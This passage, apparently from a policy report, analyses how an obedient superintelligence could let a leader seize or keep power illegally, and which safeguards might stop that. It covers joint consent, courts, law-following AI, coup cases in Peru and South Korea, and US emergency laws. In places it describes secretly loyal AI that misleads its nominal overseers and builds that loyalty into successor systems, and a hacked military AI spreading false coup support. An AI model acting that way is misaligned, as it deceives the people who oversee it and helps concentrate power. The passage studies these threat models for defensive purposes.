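In the ports case, the legislature's rule might forbid attacks that endanger a hospital. The president orders the strike, and the system finds that the shared servers hold only the hospital's billing records. Somebody then has to decide whether attacking those servers would endanger the hospital.

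Davidson and colleagues consider several ways to settle such questions and find a danger in each. The system could follow what the rule's drafters intended, but they could have intentions that nobody else had noticed in the text. It could read the text for itself, but somebody might find a loophole. Or it could predict how a court would rule and obey the prediction. This resembles the normal rule of law, except that nobody today defers to courts completely. If a supreme court baselessly announced that it now held legislative and executive power, the army would probably ignore it, whereas a system trained to defer fully would help the judges take over. Davidson and colleagues also consider having the system predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, which they admit is harder to define. Their firmest advice is to test the rules and the system beforehand on a huge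 number of strange cases.

A simpler partial answer is to let courts block orders to the superintelligence but never give them. Judges with only this power might paralyse the government, but they could not use the system to govern. The legislature could end the paralysis by rewriting the law the court applied, unless the court had based its decision on the constitution.

### Separate systems

The most ambitious design gives each branch its own superintelligence of similar strength. For example, the president's system might report that a strike on a group of hackers would be harmless. Congress's system might examine the same evidence and find that the strike would affect a hospital, perhaps because Congress asked about bystanders and the president did not. A court's system could then explain the dispute to a judge who knows nothing about computer networks.

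This advice would be very valuable, but suppose the president orders the strike anyway and Congress orders its own system to block it. Two superintelligences would then be fighting over a server, and the obvious next targets would be each other's data centres. The ambitious politicians Madison described could counteract one another for years without doing much damage, but systems like these might settle the contest in an afternoon. It would be safer to let the separate systems investigate and advise, and to require joint consent for weapons and cyberattacks.

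The systems would also have to stay equal. Suppose they start with the same effective computing power, and the president's system grows by 10 percent a month while Congress's grows by 5 percent. After one year the president's is 75 percent larger, and after three years it is more than five times as large. Presidents would always have a plausible reason for the extra growth, such as a foreign threat. A rule would therefore have to fix each branch's share of the computers, and each branch would need a way to check the others' shares.

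Giving each branch an equal share of the AI systems does not help if one builder has planted the same hidden loyalty in all of them. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems from several independent projects to monitor one another, which they note is impossible if one project is far ahead. A country that had merged its AI companies into one project could still give each branch a copy of its AI, but every copy would share any hidden flaw.

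### Safeguards for a centralised project

If a country centralises anyway, Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that draw on all three designs. The legislature would approve appointments to the top positions and removals from them. Especially dangerous decisions would need approval from several senior officials or the legislature. Legislative committees and courts would oversee the project, ideally along with allied governments. Formal rules would require the AI to follow the law and would forbid using it for the political gain of a person or party. Several public bodies would also have access to the best systems, so that no branch gained too large an advantage over the others.

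Shared access may be the most important of these safeguards, because the others assume that overseers can understand what they oversee. Davidson and colleagues want trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, to have the same access to strategic advice as the head of state. If a capability is too dangerous to share, those outsiders should at least see the records of its use.

The proposal about removals resembles a law Congress passed in 1867, which barred presidents from dismissing certain officials without the Senate's consent. Andrew Johnson dismissed his secretary of war the following year, the House impeached him, and the Senate acquitted him by one vote. The Supreme Court later said that the law had been invalid, and *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves Congress little room to try again. The Senate can still reject a president's nominees, but it probably can't stop a president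 from dismissing officials it has confirmed.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, is more concerned with accidents. The paper proposes seven features for an American government project:

1. Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after large increases in computing power, and when a model shows a dangerous ability. They have protected ways to dissent and an emergency channel to the president.
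2. Any member of the technical staff can halt a training run for a short time, and longer pauses need more senior approval. The president can also order a halt alone.
3. A civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority from Congress, decides whether to train new models and use them internally. Steps that may be irreversible need a supermajority.
4. Auditors check the project's safety work, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
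5. An intelligence division tracks rivals and plans for crises, including an attempted coup from inside the project.
6. Researchers develop ways to verify international agreements that limit AI.
7. The project plans its use of automated researchers, and the board limits how much authority they get.

Most of this guards against a system that escapes control, which is not the problem if the system obeys. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the paper's scope and wants the board to judge technical safety, not strategy. The board could decide whether it was safe to let the system act on foreign networks, but the president would still decide whether to attack the hackers.

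The rules on pausing are still useful for divided command. The president can stop a training run alone but needs the board's approval to resume it, and the same asymmetry would suit dangerous orders. Since *Slaughter*, however, the board looks weaker than it did when the paper appeared in September 2025.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would spread power beyond the government. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor alongside the people, the state and businesses, and want each to check the others. Local communities could refuse to have an AI system deployed in their area, public and private developers would compete, and AI's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Humans could override AI in high-stakes fields. At the national level, those who deploy AI would owe a legal duty to the people it affects, independent bodies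 could demand evidence, the public would have its own AI infrastructure, and AI could not make some decisions, such as criminal sentences.

An obedient superintelligence's power belongs to whoever commands it, so it is not really a fourth actor. Some of the proposals, especially expiry dates and forbidden decisions, still work as checks on that person. Human override does not, since the human might be the president. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also warn that spreading power too thinly fragments effort and sets off a race to the bottom on standards.

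### Delay in a crisis

In Gultasli's interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson says that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. Every extra approval makes this worse, since an hour of waiting could mean losing days of machine work.

Legislators could set the number of approvals each action needs by how hard it is to undo, and let the president order easily reversed actions alone. If hackers attacked the country's ports, the system could block their traffic at once on the president's word, because someone could unblock it a minute later. Wiping the hackers' servers is permanent and could wait a few hours for a judge. In some emergencies, such as an incoming missile, only an irreversible act would help and there would be no time to ask for approval. The branches would have to agree on standing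 orders for those cases in advance.

Allison Stanger argues in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) that America can beat China at the frontier of AI but not at centralisation. On this view, plurality is an advantage that an authoritarian rival cannot copy without losing control. The argument is persuasive for research, where independent teams catch each other's mistakes, but less so for a cyberattack that lasts three minutes.

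### Parties that unite the branches

Madison assumed that politicians would defend their own branch. Within a few years Americans had organised national parties, and politicians have often defended their party instead. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that the branches compete mainly when different parties control them. At President Trump's first impeachment trial in 2020, only one of the Senate's 53 Republicans voted to convict him on either charge.

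Party loyalty undermines the arithmetic for joint consent. If one party controls all three approvers and they always vote together, an abusive order gets through 20 percent of the time instead of 0.8 percent. The public would see three signatures and might believe it was much safer than it was. Separate systems would also be less effective, because a loyal congressional majority could decline to ask its system awkward questions.

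Dividing command among the branches would achieve even less in a parliamentary state with a secure majority, and almost nothing in a one-party state.

A better rule would require consent from rival parties as well as separate branches. Judges on Germany's constitutional court need a two-thirds majority in one chamber or the other, so the governing parties usually have to find a candidate the opposition can accept. Similarly, the leader of the opposition could be one of the people who must approve the most dangerous orders given to a superintelligence. Opposition parties would sometimes abuse this power to extract concessions, which is another reason to keep the list of such orders short. The list should include any order that affects an election or changes who can give the system instructions.

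### What courts can add

Judges normally act after somebody complains, and by then a superintelligence may have finished the task. Even human officials can act before a court stops them. On 15 March 2025 Judge James Boasberg ordered the American government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan deportees to El Salvador. The planes kept going, and the men spent four months in a Salvadoran prison. Deleting a server or causing a patient's death would be even harder to reverse.

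There may also be nobody able to bring a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. Similarly, the hospital in the neutral country might never learn why its servers failed, and so might be unable to show that the government was responsible.

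Courts are most useful if the system has to wait for them. A law could require the system to wait a few hours before carrying out any irreversible order, while a judge reviews it and an appointed lawyer argues for people who do not know they are affected. America's secret surveillance court has been able to call on such lawyers since 2015. Between 1979 and 2012, it refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications, though its defenders say the government changed or withdrew many weak applications before the court had to refuse them. Even so, a judge who hears mostly from officials, about technology that only they understand, will tend to agree with them.

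A court ruling that comes too late to protect one hospital can still protect others. Human agencies may take months to change their practices after losing a case, but an obedient superintelligence could apply the judgment to every pending order within seconds, if its rules required it to. When a commander gives thousands of similar orders, the ruling's effect on those orders might matter more than its effect on the original case.

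Courts can also punish a commander afterwards, though this deters American presidents less than it used to. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court gave former presidents complete immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. One or the other would probably cover orders to a military superintelligence. In the European Center for Populism Studies' *The US Supreme Court Has Created the Conditions for Democratic Backsliding*, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that democracies now often erode under cover of law, and that the court's decisions have helped make this possible. A commander with friendly judges might not need to act before the courts can respond.

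## Whether a leader could use a superintelligence to stay in power

Friendly judges would help a leader who wanted to stay in office illegally, but they are rarely enough. Somebody also has to keep the opposition out of parliament, run the police and collect the taxes. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could take over this work, and that a head of state could then seize power with hardly anyone's help. Their argument can be set out in steps:

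1. Every ruler, even a dictator, depends on the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, civil servants and the workers who keep the economy going.
2. Some of those people refuse when orders are illegal or cruel, and a ruler who expects refusals holds back.
3. Advanced AI could do these people's jobs.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person.
5. That person would no longer need the people who might refuse.

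Svolik's finding that dictators mostly lose power to their own colleagues supports the claim that rulers need cooperation. A superintelligence could, by definition, do the desk work. Replacing soldiers would also take robots, which factories would have to build, so it might happen years later. But a leader would not have to replace a whole army, since small forces have taken power before. In Dahomey (now Benin), 60 troops removed the president in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. If the system obeys its recognised commander, a leader could make it personally loyal just by ensuring that it recognises nobody else. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether refusals to cooperate restrain leaders, and the evidence on that is mixed.

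### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. The president demands that the AI put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on whether they are legal. The press protests and some officials resign, but the resignations probably speed up the change, since AI was going to replace those officials anyway. The courts, under pressure from the president, let the programme go ahead.

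Any leader would like a government that follows orders, so the president in this scenario may not want a coup, and nothing described here is one. But if this president or the next ordered something illegal, hardly anyone in the executive branch would be left to refuse.

The president's AI has singular loyalty, and everyone knows whom it obeys. A system with secret loyalty appears to serve the law or an institution but works for someone else. That would help a leader who did not officially command every system. For example, if the president's engineers had trained the legislature's AI adviser, it might give the opposition subtly bad advice. A secretly loyal system could also build the same loyalty into successors it helped design, so corrupting one generation might be enough. Davidson and colleagues think secret loyalty would be very hard to build in unnoticed today, because it would take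 a lot of work by human engineers, but much easier once AI does the engineering.

Exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else, would help a leader even if the army were still entirely human. The leader could ask it which generals would go along with a self-coup, or which steps the constitution doesn't forbid. In another scenario, plotters hack the AI system that advises the whole military and use it to tell every officer that a coup already has broad support.

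### Sixty helpers or three

Suppose a self-coup needs 60 people in key posts, such as the police chief and the commanders of the units around the capital, and each has a 0.95 probability of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 60 comply is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. If AI replaces all but three, the chance rises to 0.95³, or 86 percent, even though each remaining person is no more likely to comply than before.

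This calculation exaggerates how well human helpers protect a democracy, because a leader can often replace one person who refuses, and people do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014), based on a study of coups in Ghana, that a coup is a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to do what the others do. Hardly any soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most back the side they expect to win, regardless of which side they prefer.

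In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes how plotters make people think a coup has support. They may seize the radio station and announce that they have already won, or gather the generals and declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each general concludes that the others support it.

To allow for this, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that everyone expects the leader to win, in which case each helper complies with probability 0.999. Otherwise everyone expects the leader to lose, and each helper complies with probability 0.75. Each helper still complies about 95 percent of the time overall, but the chance that all 60 comply is far higher than in the original example.

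| How helpers decide | All comply, 60 helpers | All comply, 3 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 5% | 86% |
| By backing the expected winner | 75% | 88% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how AI might add much less to a leader's chances than the first calculation suggests. When people move together, a leader who looks strong can already get 60 of them to comply.

Replacing human helpers with machines matters most when the leader looks weak, because human helpers then desert and the attempt to stay in power can collapse within hours. Machines would carry on, which would give the leader time to recover and might persuade the remaining humans that the leader was going to win. Davidson thinks that controlling 10 percent of the machines could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Building military AI to stay neutral in such a crisis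 could therefore help whoever acted first.

### The record of self-coups

Most self-coups succeed, so refusals are not a dependable safeguard. In *What is a self-coup?*, published in The African Mirror, John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile data on coups, count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders from 1945 to December 2024. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. Goldsmith's count of 147 is much higher partly because it covers all sitting leaders, including unelected ones.

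Over half of the 46 attempts targeted the courts or the legislature, and about 40 percent tried to undermine an election or keep its winner out of office. Only a quarter involved declaring an emergency. The attempts that failed did so mostly because military and party leaders defected, sometimes after crowds had protested.

A typical president who attempted a self-coup would not have an 80 percent chance of success, though, because leaders mostly try when they expect to win. Datasets may also miss plans that generals reject in private before any attempt, so refusals probably prevent more self-coups than these figures show.

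### Peru, 1992

On 5 April 1992 President Alberto Fujimori of Peru, whose party held a minority of seats in Congress, announced on television that he was dissolving it. He had secured the army's support in advance, and soldiers closed the Congress building and the courts. Most Peruvians told pollsters they approved. Under foreign pressure, he held an election that November for a new congress, and his supporters won. The new congress wrote a constitution that allowed him to run again. He won the presidency in 1995 and again in 2000, in an election that observers condemned.

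Everyone whose help Fujimori needed for his coup in April 1992 gave it, so a superintelligence would hardly have improved his chances. Staying in power took more work. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and recorded many of the payments on video. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that a typical bribe to a channel owner was about a hundred times as large as one to a politician. In September 2000, one of the few independent channels broadcast a video of Montesinos paying a congressman to change sides. Fujimori's government fell apart within weeks, and in November he tried to resign by fax from Japan.

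A superintelligence would have helped him most in those eight years. It could have done much of the spying and propaganda without bribes, and fewer accomplices would have meant fewer recordings to leak.

### Seoul, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on television at 10:27 pm on 3 December 2024. The constitution obliged him to lift it if a majority of the National Assembly's 300 members demanded it. The opposition had a majority, so he could keep martial law in force only by preventing a vote. About 280 elite troops went to the Assembly, according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Were Different*, along with large numbers of police.

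Several people obstructed Yoon. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled flights over Seoul, refused three times to let the troops' helicopters through because nobody would tell him clearly what they were for. Won (2025) estimates in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* that Kim's refusals delayed the troops by 40 minutes. All seven members of a military legal office objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The deputy head of the intelligence service did nothing when Yoon called to ask him to help with arrests. The head of the special forces defied an order to drag lawmakers out of the building because he judged it illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

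Outside, thousands of people blocked military vehicles and helped members over the walls (Amnesty International, *A 6-hour lesson from Korea*, 2025). At 1:02 am, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

The defence ministry honoured 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders that night, but some accounts of the night have since become less flattering. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had won praise for telling his troops not to cross the bridge that leads to the Assembly. In August 2026 prosecutors charged him with taking part in the insurrection. The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that they accuse him of sending men toward the Assembly with batons and not promptly withdrawing them. An earlier prosecutor had considered his response passive or even a refusal.

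The police chief ignored an order to arrest legislators, but the Constitutional Court removed him from office for trying to keep them out of the Assembly. GIGA (2025), a German research institute's study of the crisis, points out that much of the deployed force complied, and that a less amateurish attempt might have worked. Singh's theory explains these officers' behaviour at least as well as conscience does. Many seem to have done as little as they could until they knew who was winning, and that was enough to let the Assembly vote.

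In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office by eight votes to none. *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* attributes the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, partly for sending presidential guards to resist his arrest, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*.

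In the latest judgment, on 4 December, an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to provoke an attack that would justify martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). Some of the people who helped him have also gone to prison, including his prime minister, Han Duck-soo, who received 15 years on appeal for his part in the insurrection.

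### The same night with obedient machines

Suppose Yoon had commanded an obedient superintelligence that ran South Korea's air traffic control, police and special forces that night. It would have cleared the helicopters as soon as their pilots asked at 10:46 pm, and they would have landed at about 11:00, two hours before the vote, when many members were still on their way. Police robots would already have closed the gates and been watching the walls. The system would have found the 14 people the defence minister wanted to locate, including the Assembly's speaker, by tracking their phones. It would have removed the members who did get inside when Yoon ordered it to, and had the election commission's servers in a van by midnight.

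Yoon might still have failed. He would have had to order machines to push back a crowd of thousands, perhaps injuring people on live video, and he might have lost his nerve. He also lacked the support of his own party's leaders, and 18 of its members voted against him. But the Assembly probably could not have voted that night, and a vote would have mattered less if no soldiers could change sides in response.

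The difference would have been at least as large in the following weeks. Investigators first tried to arrest Yoon at his residence in early January 2025, but his guards stopped them. They succeeded on 15 January because most of the guards stood aside, which obedient robots would not have done. The Constitutional Court has no troops of its own, and all the judgments against Yoon depended on people who were willing to treat him as a suspect instead of a president. He could have ignored those judgments for as long as the robots obeyed him.

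### AI that follows the law

Engineers could train a superintelligence to refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a paper by O'Keefe, Winter and two colleagues, calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". A law-following superintelligence would put the law above the leader's orders. In Seoul, it would have refused to clear the Assembly building, because the constitution plainly entitled the Assembly to vote.

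Some of Yoon's other orders would have been harder to judge. A president may send drones over a hostile neighbour, but these flights were criminal because of their purpose. Even the declaration of martial law was not insurrection in itself. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the trial court looked for an intent to overturn the constitutional order and found it mainly in the use of troops against the Assembly. The court reached its verdict more than 14 months after the declaration. A superintelligence could do the legal reasoning in minutes, but it might not have the evidence.

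Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could give the system false information, or have another AI search for a loophole that human soldiers would dismiss as ridiculous.

Colonel Kim's refusals suggest a partial answer. He could refuse without knowing that the operation was unconstitutional, because the request for clearance did not properly explain its purpose. Ordinary procedural rules, such as requiring a request to explain its purpose, are much easier to build into a machine than a theory of the constitution. A leader could lie about the purpose, but the lie would be on record.

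Law-following AI protects much less against a leader who changes the law first. In Venezuela and Hungary, leaders gradually removed checks on their power, often through legislatures and courts that they had filled with supporters. A law-following system would have helped them with every step that was legal. Chin and Wright leave such cases out of their count because the steps were legal. Their example is President Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got around his term limit in 2017 with the courts' approval.

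Davidson thinks that under current American law it might be legal to build military robots that simply follow the president's instructions. A legislature would have to forbid such robots before the armed forces bought any, and stop the president from having the AI system retrained later. A short list of orders that the system must always refuse, such as an order to prevent the legislature from meeting, would probably be more robust than a general duty to obey the law.

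### Leaders who never try

Self-coups are rare in long-established democracies, and many leaders would not attempt one even if they were sure to succeed. Chin and Wright think a long democratic history builds public support that protects democracy. If they are right, the danger is mostly in younger democracies, which are unlikely to build the first superintelligence.

This is reassuring, but less so than it was. A third of the attempts in Chin and Wright's data took place in the decade before 2024, and they include President Trump's effort to overturn his defeat in 2020. More importantly, leaders in old democracies have had good reason to expect failure. The American military is strongly attached to the constitution, and each officer expects the others to be too. Nobody can tell from the record how many presidents were restrained by their principles and how many by the expectation of failure.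 A life sentence like Yoon's is also a much stronger deterrent to a leader who thinks there is a one in five chance of failing than to one who thinks there is none.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. A superintelligence might give that opportunity to a leader who took office with no plan to seize power.

### Rival AI projects

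If competing projects had systems of similar strength, they could expose a president who misused one of those systems. This is part of Davidson and Hadshar's case against merging the projects. It seems the strongest of the objections, as long as the systems are similar.

Competing AI systems might not stay similar for long. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. If that happened, a competitor only four months behind would be trying to restrain a system about three years ahead of its own. A leading project is also least likely to share the most dangerous abilities, such as hacking and weapons design.

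Rivals would also have to decide to resist. A company considering whether to defy a president would be much like a general during a coup. It might lose everything if it acted alone, and it might not know what other companies would do. The president could also send police to its data centres. Competing projects would therefore help most before a self-coup began, when exposing the plan was still fairly safe.

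### When officials obstruct an elected government

Officials who can refuse a would-be dictator can also refuse an elected government with a lawful policy. In March 1914 about sixty British cavalry officers at the Curragh, in Ireland, said they would rather accept dismissal than act against Ulster's opponents of Irish self-government. The House of Commons had already passed the self-government bill twice. The war secretary gave the officers a written assurance that the army would not be used to force self-government on Ulster. The cabinet disowned the assurance within days, but it could no longer count on the army there.

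O'Keefe and colleagues accept that helping a president carry out an agenda has benefits, and that people reasonably disagree about how much officials should be able to slow it down. Voters who elect a government to build houses or cut spending have a fair complaint if civil servants quietly prevent it. An obedient superintelligence would not obstruct the government this way, which is a good reason not to insist that humans keep every job in which they could refuse orders.

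A government could have the system obey lawful orders on ordinary policy and refuse only orders that would keep its commander in power illegally. Human officials have never drawn that line reliably. The officers at the Curragh resisted a policy they disliked, while many officers in Seoul went along with an attack on the legislature. A machine could be more consistent if it could tell the two kinds of order apart. It would have the most trouble with orders like the one for Yoon's drone flights, which look like national defence to anyone who does not know the reason for them.

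## Emergency powers as a route to executive control

A president may be able to take command of a superintelligence legally, without a new law, by combining emergency laws that Congress passed decades ago. Suppose a private company owns the system, no statute gives anyone in the government command of it, and hackers have just shut down the ports. The president could use those emergency laws to direct much of the system's work within days. The Cairo Review suggests that state control of AI labs may grow in this way, through improvised responses to crises more than through legislation.

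### The American statutes

The president would probably start by declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which does not define the term. A declaration makes available well over a hundred powers in other statutes, although the president has to name each one before using it. The declaration lasts for a year, and the president can renew it indefinitely. Presidents of both parties have kept renewing the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

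Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both chambers alone. Since *INS v. Chadha*, it has had to pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more useful for gaining command and requires no declaration. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that a president can make companies accept government contracts and perform them before other work whenever the president "deems" this necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control how a material reaches the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government could not otherwise get enough without seriously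 disrupting civilian supply.

A contract for a superintelligence's work could reserve most of its computing capacity for whatever tasks officials send, unlike a contract for steel, which specifies what the company must deliver. The company would still own the system, but the president would command it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president might also use the Act to allocate computing power away from everyone else, effectively banning large training runs outside a government project. Lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

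Presidents already interpret the Defense Production Act broadly. President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI developers report their safety tests, and the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in 2026. In October, President Trump turned to it to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Grabow (2026) calls the Act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" in *The Defense Production Act*.

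The Act does not let a president seize a company, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The rest of the Act is due to expire on 11 December 2026, because a stopgap budget law, printed in the Congressional Record, extended it by only ten weeks. That law passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let the Act lapse before, including during the Gulf War, but has renewed it at least 53 times.

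A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would let presidents use the power over contracts only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. It would probably restrict presidents less than its supporters hope, since a president can declare a national emergency alone. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, and more than a year later OpenOMB's budget record *Defense Production Act* cites that declaration in support of spending under the Act.

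The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. After an attack on the ports, the president could freeze foreign investors' shares in the AI company or stop it from serving foreign customers. But the power to block transactions does not include the power to tell an American company what its system should do. The statute also exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they stopped Trump from banning TikTok. A company could argue that the exemption covers a model's weights too.

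The Supreme Court read the International Emergency Economic Powers Act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026. Trump had used the act to impose tariffs, and the government argued that the power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the court, rejected that argument (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026). The vote was six to three, with Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissenting (National Agricultural Law Center, *Supreme Court Vacates IEEPA Tariffs*).

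The court ruled that the word "regulate" did not authorize tariffs, so it is unlikely to read the word as authorizing command of a superintelligence. But some of the tariffs had been in force for about a year before the ruling, and Trump announced new ones under another statute the same day.

### Truman and the steel mills

If no statute fits, a president can claim inherent authority, meaning power that comes directly from the Constitution. President Truman did so on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the court that seizing the mills amounted to making law, which only Congress may do.

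Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought a president's power depended on what Congress had done about the matter, and he distinguished three situations.

| What Congress has done | The president's power, according to Jackson | A possible order about a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest, since the president has Congress's powers as well | Making the company perform a defence contract before its other work |
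| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain, in a "zone of twilight" where much depends on events | Having the system block the hackers' traffic for a few hours |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | At its "lowest ebb", with only the powers that Congress cannot touch | Sending troops to take over the data centres and replace the managers |

Jackson put Truman's seizure in the bottom row because Congress had already dealt with such seizures in three laws, and Truman had followed none of them. A president's seizure of an AI company today would probably belong there too. The president's case would be weaker than Truman's in one respect, because the Defense Production Act no longer has the requisition power it contained in 1952. Truman's lawyers had dismissed that power as too cumbersome, and Congress let it expire in 1953.

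The president's lawyers could argue that letting a power expire is not the same as forbidding its use. They could also cite a provision of the conscription laws that still lets a president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, and they would surely argue that a data centre is a plant. Their case would be strongest after an actual attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the blockade of Southern ports that President Lincoln had ordered before Congress could meet, reasoning that a president has to resist an attack without waiting for a vote.

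The New Republic's 2023 essay *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urges a president to declare an emergency and put government directors on the boards of AI companies. The directors could not vote, but they could read every internal document about AI. The essay distinguishes *Youngstown* on the ground that steel mills did not threaten the state's existence. This is a poor reading of the case, which was about which branch may authorise a seizure, not how dangerous the mills were. A stronger argument is that directors who only read documents have not seized anything. However, such directors would give the president oversight but not command.

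The essay adds that in a true emergency a president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln ignored Chief Justice Taney's 1861 ruling on imprisonment without trial, which Taney had no troops to enforce. Truman, by contrast, returned the steel mills as soon as the Court ruled against him. A strike of more than seven weeks followed without crippling the war effort.

The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 55 days after the seizure, which is quick for that court. In that time, each copy of the faster system that Davidson and colleagues consider would do about 45 years of work. A court can make a president return a steel mill in much the same condition. But if a president had spent those days using a superintelligence to break into foreign networks, study judges' private messages and design its successor, returning the data centres would undo very little. Judges could halt a seizure of data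 centres within hours if they were willing to act before hearing all the evidence, but they are least willing to do that when the president says the country is under attack.

### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

British ministers can seize more than an American president can, but for less time. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations that do nearly anything an act of parliament could, including confiscating property without compensation. The regulations must be proportionate and urgently necessary, and they may not ban strikes or change the Human Rights Act. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

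Emergency regulations in Britain lapse unless parliament approves them, whereas an American emergency can continue without a vote in Congress. The British rule is a better safeguard, but a government with a secure majority would win the vote.

British governments have avoided the Act altogether. Strict limits in one emergency law are of little use while ministers can choose a less strict one, as they did during the 2020 pandemic. They imposed the first English lockdown on 26 March under a 1984 public health law with weaker parliamentary controls, and the House of Commons did not vote on the regulations until 4 May.

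### Whether law can contain an emergency

Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown* also discusses Germany's Weimar Republic, whose constitution let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency. Governments of every kind used the power, more than 250 times in thirteen years, until Hitler persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend those rights, which were never restored. Jackson suspected that the framers of the American constitution had left out such a clause because they thought "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

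The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, meaning the moment when normal law no longer applies. Lawmakers cannot list every emergency in advance or specify what each will require, so somebody must decide without legal guidance, and that person holds the real power in the state. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, which does not refute his argument but does show that it can lead to support for dictatorship.

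The American political scientist Clinton Rossiter thought law could control emergency rule better. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) studies emergency rule in ancient Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concludes that a democracy sometimes has to accept "the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". Rossiter's model was the early Roman dictator, whom a consul appointed for no more than six months. He proposed conditions for a modern equivalent. The person who will use the powers should not decide when they begin or end, the law should fix an end in advance, and no change should last beyond the crisis. The National Emergencies Act does not meet the most important of these conditions, since the president starts the emergency, uses the powers and decides whether to renew them.

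Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *The Executive Unbound* (2010), consider such conditions mostly useless. They argue that legislatures and courts know too little and act too slowly in a crisis, so the executive has to lead. In their view, politics restrains presidents instead, because they need votes, allies and public trust. A president who wants the public to grant more power has to show good faith, for example by appointing members of the other party.

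Elections have sometimes ended emergency rule. Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared an emergency in June 1975 after a court annulled her election to parliament. She jailed her opponents and censored the press. In 1977 she called an election, lost it and left office. Her intelligence service had reportedly told her she would win. A superintelligence would have given her an accurate forecast, and she might well have put off the vote.

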